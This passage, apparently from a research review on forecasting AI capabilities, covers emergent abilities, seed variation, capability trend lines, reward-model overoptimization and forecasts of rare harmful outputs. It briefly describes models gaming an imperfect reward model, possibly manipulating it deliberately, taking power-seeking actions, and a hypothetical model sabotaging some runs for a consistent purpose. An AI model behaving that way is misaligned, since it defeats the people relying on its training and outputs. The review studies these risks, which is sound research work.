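| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of right answers stays near zero and then rises abruptly. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.001 chance of answering each question correctly will fail every question on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

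Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they still scored whole answers but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model gives the right option the highest probability.

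They even produced a jump on purpose by applying a strict score to networks that reconstruct small photographs. Their model of the scores assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. They acknowledge that this is untrue, but the model fitted the arithmetic results reasonably well.

The jumps still matter because, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, the strict score is often the one people care about. A program with one wrong token in twenty may not run. If per-token accuracy improves predictably, a developer can forecast the strict score from it, but small errors in the per-token forecast become larger errors in the strict score. A forecast of 0.95 per token implies that the model will get 60 percent of ten-token answers right. If the true value is 0.93, it will get 48 percent right.

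Some jumps also appear under continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models of equal loss and scored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score. Both measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold, as accuracy did. Snell and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU with a score based on probabilities. But the jumps disappeared under the Brier score on the BIG-Bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues examined with Google's LaMDA models. The choice of score therefore explains the jumps on many tasks, but not all.

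### The probability of wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast even when they show no jump. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to the wrong options, because the score depends on how the model divides probability among them. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. The loss on that answer is 0.92 nats however the remaining 0.6 is divided. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the model picks the right answer and scores 1. If one wrong option gets the full 0.6, the model picks that option and scores 0.

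Schaeffer and colleagues followed individual questions through five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer among all possible continuations had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When they divided this probability by the total probability of the listed options, the share of questions with such a correlation fell to about 40 percent. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore the correlation, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

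Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Shifting probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the score, depending on whether either was close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some signs that such trends exist, but they also found that the probability of wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

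The wording of a prompt can also create a jump. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating emergence as a claim about a particular series of models and a particular measurement. It then recommends checking whether the scoring method produced the jump before concluding that a new mechanism has formed.

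### Sudden learning

In some cases a new mechanism has clearly formed. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles such as addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks soon got all the training examples right but failed on examples they had not seen. Many training steps later, their accuracy on unseen examples rose quickly to nearly 100 percent, which the researchers called grokking. The training loss gave little sign of this rise beforehand because it was already close to zero.

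Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer that had learned such a task and found that it added numbers by combining rotations around a circle. They then measured this mechanism at earlier points in training and found that it had developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause that didn't show up in the usual scores. However, they knew what to measure only because they had first worked out how the finished network did the task.

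*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, concludes that if an ability can appear after a little extra training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorize it before generalizing. They still acquire some abilities suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size and checkpoints saved throughout training. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits, the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints.

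The jump coincided with a change in attention, the operation by which a transformer collects information from earlier tokens. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention over those tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the position in the earlier sequence to copy from.

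To test whether the patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took them from up to 16 heads in the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else it needed. The evidence is strong for these tasks, but the tasks are simple, and in the main experiments each consisted of a single prompt.

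### Same recipe, different result

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. In Baherwani's experiments, some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence, while others of the same size did. All ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

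Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this variation in much larger groups of runs. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to do the longer sums and others mostly failing. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst token, so the scoring had not created them.

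A gradual change can look like a jump when the scores of training runs fall into two clusters. Suppose successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 5 percent, and the chance of success rises from 40 percent at one model size to 60 percent at the next. The average score rises from 39 to 56 percent, but the median run's score jumps from 5 to 90 percent. Researchers who train only one model of each size, as they usually do, may see a sharp threshold at either size, or none at all.

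The addition experiments also had a real threshold. No model succeeded below a certain number of layers or attention heads, and a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks reached that number. But most runs still failed at that size, so testing one run per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

Training many large language models from scratch is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, nearly all the models failed to answer in the required format. At 10 percent the models split into two clusters, and above 20 percent all of them scored near chance or better. The losses on MMLU questions also formed clusters,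 but the distribution of training losses had a single smooth hump. A developer could not have told from the training loss alone which models had learned to answer the questions.

Zhao and colleagues studied how models generalize, which is closer to behavior than to ability. They trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. Most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule to every new sentence that distinguished the two, but some applied the incorrect rule every time.

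These results show that size, data and recipe do not fully determine what a model can do, even when they determine its loss. The seed also matters, but it is useless as a state variable because nobody can predict from it what the model will be able to do. A law could at best give the probability that a run succeeds, which would be hard to check for the largest models because a developer usually trains each one only once.

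### Curves that turn or bend

On some tasks, larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes examples collected through a public contest. In one, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead. A lower loss on ordinary text can make this error more likely, since the familiar ending is usually the right prediction there. Jason Wei and colleagues later found that several of these trends reversed in still larger models, so that performance plotted against model size is U-shaped.

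Opposite trends can also hide each other. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in multiple-choice tests by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while on easy questions it rose, dipped and then rose again. In the average, the early trends roughly canceled. These invented scores, in percent, illustrate the effect:

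| | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60 | 68 | 62 | 80 |
| Hard questions | 40 | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 68 |

A forecaster can't predict the jump from the average, but can see in the separate rows that something is changing. Sorting the questions could therefore help with forecasting, as the study suggests.

Random variation between training runs also produces U-shaped curves. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count, average accuracy fell over part of the range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving across the whole range.

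Caballero and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for curves that turn or bend, which they called a broken neural scaling law. With one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the scale, and the other letters are constants to fit. When x is far below d, the bracketed part is close to 1 and y − a follows a power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f determines how gradual the bend is. Each additional factor of the same kind adds another bend, and negative exponents allow the curve to reverse direction.

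The formula can describe many kinds of curves after the fact, but a sharp bend has almost no effect on data from before it. Take c₁ = 1 and f = 0.2. At one tenth of the scale of the bend, x/d is 0.1 and (x/d)⁵ is 0.00001, so the bend lowers y − a by only two parts in a million. No experiment could measure that, so nobody could estimate d from runs at that scale. The formula is therefore of little help in predicting abilities that no existing model has.

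### Forecasting a jump

Snell and colleagues looked for signs of a coming jump by fine-tuning models that were still at chance on a task, that is, by training them further on examples of it. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss, and therefore earlier in training, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the rise came at a still higher loss.

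They described each curve as a flat line followed by a rising one, with the corner at a loss of E. The corner moved with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to

E = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. Extrapolating D down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, using open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On every benchmark, the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. In the best cases, they could forecast the threshold from models trained with a quarter of the compute. Forecasts of loss can span a much larger gap in compute. Marin's used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted.

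An error of 0.1 nats matters more at lower losses, where the same improvement takes a larger increase in compute. Under the replicated Chinchilla constants, lowering the loss from 2.53 to 2.43 nats takes about 2.3 times the compute, while lowering it from 2.08 to 1.98 takes about 14 times. The method also needs training examples for the ability, so it can't find an ability that nobody has thought of.

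In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when induction would appear within a single training run. A model capable of induction predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. This takes two attention heads working in sequence. The first, a previous-token head, records which token came before each position, and the second uses this record to find what to copy. Since the previous-token head usually forms first, Howe used its formation as an early sign that induction would follow.

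In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15 percent of training. A training-loss threshold ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, because the loss did not drop until induction was already appearing.

Howe then fixed a rule in advance that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning, and tested it on new runs. It was right for 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and for 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule transferred better between settings. Under this rule, induction appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, so a warning at step 5,000 implies induction at about step 5,950. Howe fixed a range around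 this ratio and tested it at a new learning rate, where it was right for all five runs.

The warning sign can also fail completely. Howe designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful for another purpose, and trained ten networks that could not learn induction. The warning sign gave false alarms for all ten. Combining this internal sign with early signs of copying in the network's output removed them.

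All of this is about one ability in very small networks, and researchers had already worked out its mechanism. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of large models also lack the dozens of repeat runs that this kind of calibration requires.

### What a theory of phase transitions would need

Wei and colleagues compared emergence to a phase transition. Physicists can often calculate where a phase transition will occur before they observe it. For example, the van der Waals equation gives a critical temperature of 8a/(27Rb), above which no pressure can liquefy a gas. An experimenter can estimate the equation's constants, a and b, by measuring how far the gas departs from the ideal gas law. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used measurements of helium gas to estimate its critical temperature at about 5 kelvins before he first liquefied it in 1908.

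This works because a single equation covers both gas and liquid, and the bend in its low-temperature curve allows more than one volume at the same pressure. The Chinchilla formula has no such bend. Its terms fall smoothly whatever the constants, so even a perfect fit could not predict a jump.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived an equation that does allow for an abrupt change, for a network with one attention layer that learns to copy the previous token. They described the network's state by a single number, the strength of the copying pattern relative to evenly spread attention. From the architecture and the task, they calculated a function of this number that works like the free energy of a material, which is lowest in the stable phase. The function has two low points, one for even attention and one for copying. With few training examples,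 the low point for even attention is deeper. The two are equally deep at about 300 examples, and with more examples the one for copying is deeper.

The trained networks switched to copying at the boundary the theory predicted, across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. The number of examples needed grows with sequence length L roughly as L(ln L)², so going from 25 to 50 tokens takes about three times as many.

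Lavie and colleagues conclude that an observer could not detect this kind of jump coming from any earlier measurement. The theory can still locate the jump because it starts from the task and the architecture rather than from a trend. When they replaced standard attention with a simpler, linear form, copying developed gradually, and an observer could have tracked it. How much warning a developer gets may therefore depend on the architecture.

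Lavie and colleagues could do the calculation because they designed the task and so knew which two patterns would compete. Nobody has a list of the abilities a language model trained on trillions of tokens could learn, or a number for how far each has developed. The theory also assumes a very wide network and random, unstructured text.

Even a complete theory might not predict when an abrupt change will happen. Thermodynamics gives the freezing point of water, but nobody can say exactly when a drop of very pure water cooled below that point will freeze. The differences between seeds in Baherwani's experiments look similar. In Lavie's experiments with standard attention, every run found the better solution, but the task was far simpler than language.

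Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, took the opposite approach and looked for state variables they could measure in any language model. They used two, which describe how a network represents the tokens of a document. The first is how far the document's average representation lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is the number of directions in which the document's tokens vary. In eight trained models from five families, the two values settled into the same small region as text passed through the layers. In most of 156 networks with random weights, the values drifted away from that region.

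Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through training. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of its later-layer measurements in this region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. They interpret the jump as a phase transition, but they located it by measurement and have no equation that would have predicted it.

The transition also comes too early to explain most abilities. It is over after 0.4 percent of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. In the smaller Pythia models that Howe examined, induction appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000. If the larger model follows the same schedule, it reached the region before it acquired even this simple ability, and we cannot use the two variables to tell a model that has a later ability from one that lacks it.

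## What regularities have been measured in capabilities and behavior?

A model's scores on different tests tend to rise together, so results on a few simple tests predict results on harder ones quite well. Forecasts of how fast capability will grow have been less accurate, because the two best-known trend lines became steeper after people started extrapolating them. Researchers have also found formulas for some kinds of behavior, including one that uses a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst response among 90,000. Each formula applies to a fixed model or training setup. Training that improves behavior in one context often leaves it unchanged in others.

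### A few factors behind many tests

Researchers have to train a series of models to fit an ordinary scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 public models from 21 families, which different developers had trained on different data. They collected the models' scores on eight common benchmarks, including exam questions, school mathematics and programming, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

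One sum, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. Adding a second, which emphasizes mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97 percent. Ruan and colleagues use these sums in place of compute. With a single factor S, their observational scaling law is

S = θ log C + ν

ln[A/(1 − A)] = βS + α

Here C is the training compute and A is the accuracy on some other task. The constants θ and ν belong to a family of models, while α and β belong to the task. Suppose a task has α = −4 and β = 1. A model with S = 3 then gets 27 percent of the answers right, and a model with S = 4.5 gets 62 percent. One family may need ten times as much compute to reach S = 4.5 as to reach S = 3, while another, with better training data, may reach 4.5 with the compute the first family needed for 3. The second equation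 predicts the same accuracy for any two models with S = 4.5, whichever family they belong to. It also works for models such as GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published, because S is calculated from test scores.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. Some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, were ones that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With so many models, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves, and S predicted them much better than compute did. In another test, the law predicted GPT-4's score on agent tasks, which require many actions in sequence, from models no better than GPT-3.5.

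They also recorded their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since, including Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the most capable open models. The predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than the first tests provided, because in those the researchers already had the results and made some choices after seeing them. For arithmetic, for example, they lowered the cutoff between weaker and stronger models because too many of the weaker ones were already nearly perfect.

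S is a better candidate state variable than loss because it works across model families with different training recipes. But a developer can measure S only on an existing model. To forecast it for a planned model, the developer needs θ and ν, and estimating those requires several earlier models from the same family. The law also relates test scores only to other test scores, so it can miss an ability that varies independently of the eight benchmarks.

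### Attainable scores and learned forecasts

A developer with a fixed budget may want to know how good a model could be after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 7,000 models with public weights. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th-percentile score among models with the same pretraining compute. For example, the attainable score on an instruction-following test is 83 percent with 10²⁴ pretraining operations.

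To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods by date, fitted a curve to one period and compared it with models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. An error of that size can still put 4 percent of models above the curve instead of 2. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points on this measure, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The comparison between periods covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both, so it did not test forecasts for larger models.

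On hard mathematics problems, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Compute therefore predicts the attainable score only while training recipes stay about the same, and in mathematics they changed. When Zhang and colleagues later tested about 2,400 models from outside the original collection, released up to March 2026, most of the scores above the old curves were again in mathematics.

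Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. From the first 20 percent of a new run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the remaining 80 percent, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves fitted separately for each task had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the curves used the true future loss.

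The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one that was not a pure transformer. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves. Most of its advantage came from the earlier scores on the same task. Adding the losses on individual tokens improved its predictions slightly, but adding the average loss did not. This is further evidence that averaging discards information about particular abilities.

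All these runs had finished before Hu and colleagues made their predictions, so they tested the network on held-out data, not on future runs. A developer can use the network to decide whether to stop a disappointing run. But it has no constants to compare between recipes, and its user cannot tell in advance which kinds of runs it will get wrong. It does give a range for each prediction, and the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent.

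### Two scales for general capability

Epoch AI also uses the tendency of scores to rise together in its Capabilities Index. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a plain average would be unfair to models that took the hard ones. Designers of school exams solve the same problem with item response theory. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes for a related mathematics index, a model with ability s answers a question correctly with probability

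1/(1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the known results. For a question with a = 0.1, a gain of 14 points in ability multiplies the odds of success by four, so a 20 percent chance becomes 50 percent. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set his using the freezing and boiling points of water.

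METR measures difficulty in human working time instead. It gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for a model's time horizon, which corresponds to this success curve:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with h = 12 hours, this is 3 hours if β is 1 and 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

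Two constants fix the whole curve, so the 80 percent horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. METR (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's 80 percent horizon can fall because the model got better at long tasks. Success on long tasks flattens the fitted curve, which lowers the estimated success rate on short tasks even if the model does them as well as before.

Equal increases in human task time also don't always add equal difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.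 This means that progress can be uneven even when the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

### Trends that became steeper

The best score on the Epoch index among models without long written reasoning rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A faster trend of 14 points a year began with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Extending the slower trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but the record that month was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11.

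The steeper line, which Epoch fitted to the data available on September 1, has done better. For November 9, when Fable 5.2 came out, it gives about 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's result was at the upper edge of that interval. This one result is compatible with the existing trend, but it could also be the first sign of another acceleration.

Epoch's April report had tested whether the break was real on four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared their predictions with the later part. On the general index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. On a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. The programming data covered only about a year before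 reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a break there.

Epoch also notes that written reasoning, more reinforcement learning, and more computation for each answer arrived within a few months of each other. The trends don't show the effect of each change separately. Nobody could have fitted the second line in advance, because fitting it requires data from reasoning models.

METR's trend has a similar history. METR originally estimated that horizons double every 7 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the original rate it would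 have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

People who tried to allow for such changes also had trouble. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60 percent range from 15 to 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the 5 hours of the best model in January. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median. This is an imperfect test of the forecast because the tasks had changed.

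*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's early 2026 update, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, so growth had not slowed by November. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four curves fit METR's data about equally well but diverge widely when extrapolated. A good fit to past horizons is therefore weak evidence for any particular forecast.

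### What the calendar leaves out

Like the release date in Ivanov's formula, the calendar date in these trends is not a state variable. OpenAI and Meta both released models on July 9, 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 on the Epoch index and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 154. The trend line describes only models that set a record. If developers halved their spending on compute, the line would still give the same forecast.

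The measurements behind a trend can be fairly sound even if the trend is not a law. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some of these times come from only a few people, and METR had to guess when nobody finished the task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

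The horizons were less reliable than their doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors affect the doubling time less because they affect all models alike. If the true horizons of two models are 2.3 times METR's estimates of 6 and 12 hours, they are 13.8 and 27.6 hours, and the second is still twice the first.

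However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

### Too much of an imperfect reward

All the regularities so far concern what a model can do. The best-established formula for how training changes what a model tends to produce comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimize a language model to score well on it. The reward model is imperfect. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long. With enough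 optimization, the language model's score therefore keeps rising while its answers get worse.

To measure this cheaply, Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human judges. Its score counted as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and optimized language models against these imitations. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and used its square root, d. The true reward R, relative to the starting model, followed one of two formulas:

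best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative constants α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the formula gives this curve:

| Number of answers, n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
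| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The true reward is highest at d = α/(2β), which here is 2, or about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a lower true reward than choosing from 10. The reward returns to its starting value at twice the peak's distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the reward returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

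Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula had predicted the result. Its constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict how high the true reward would get for a given size. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so users can optimize further against them before the answers get worse. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at about the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

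KL divergence fails as a state variable when the optimization method changes. Reinforcement learning increased it much more than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so two models with equal KL divergence could have very different true rewards. Some changes to a model also increase KL divergence without affecting the reward. KL divergence works well within one method, but a developer has to fit the constants again for the other.

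Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what happens if developers split the optimization into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh judgments for each round. Under simplifying assumptions, the true reward after reinforcement learning is βd ln k higher than after a single round covering the same distance. They left this prediction for others to test. They also warned that the laws might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which their own models were not.

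Later work extended the formula to *direct alignment* methods, such as direct preference optimization, which learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the true reward, here the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one, still rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Because it was fitted after the results were known, this is evidence about the shape of the curve, not a forecast.

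The original formulas also leave out the amount of human feedback. Gao and colleagues found that more feedback raised the true reward, and that a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, but the formulas' constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the number of comparisons as a variable. The curve and the position of its peak both depend on this number, so a developer who collects more comparisons should also change how far to optimize.

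### Forecasting the worst response

A model can have an acceptable average reward and still give a few dangerous responses. Testing may miss them, because a developer may try a thousand queries before release and users may then send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses this problem by adapting a method that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

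For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This reveals far more than a single response would. If the probability is one in a million, the researcher can calculate it from the model's token probabilities without ever seeing the output. The highest probabilities in the sample turn out to follow a pattern:

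−ln p_n ≈ c·n^(−k)

Here p_n is the highest probability expected among n queries, and c and k are constants fitted to the upper end of the sample. The formula comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample and requires little knowledge of the rest.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a 0.0001 percent probability of producing a bad response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.01 percent probability. Then −ln p, where p is this probability, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 6.1 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2 percent, and 4.1 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7 percent. A tester who drew one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no bad responses.

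Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for harmful chemical information and power-seeking actions against samples up to three orders of magnitude larger. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are crude compared with forecasts of loss, since a forecast of 1.7 percent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 17 percent. But developers can still use them to anticipate failures that never occurred in the original test.

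The forecast applies to one finished model, so it doesn't predict how more training would change the risk. It also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. Someone who deliberately searches for a way around the model's safeguards is not drawing queries at random from the same collection, so they could cause failures that the forecast doesn't predict.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

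In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into bias, which comes from repeating the same mistake, and variance, which comes from answering inconsistently. They call the share of error that comes from variance the model's incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

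In all the tasks and leading models tested, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models were usually more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were about as incoherent or more so. Averaging several attempts reduced the incoherence, as expected for random errors, but this isn't possible when an action cannot be undone.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that highly capable AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements only partly support this. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, total error shrinks by 80 percent but incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent. Occasional misconduct can also be mistaken for randomness, because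 a model that sabotages one run in ten, always for the same purpose, would have a large variance.

The relation between incoherence and task length has a known direction but so far no formula. Hägele and colleagues predict that it will continue as models take on harder tasks, which can be tested on future models. But they did not forecast how incoherent any particular model would be before measuring it.

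### How far alignment training carries over

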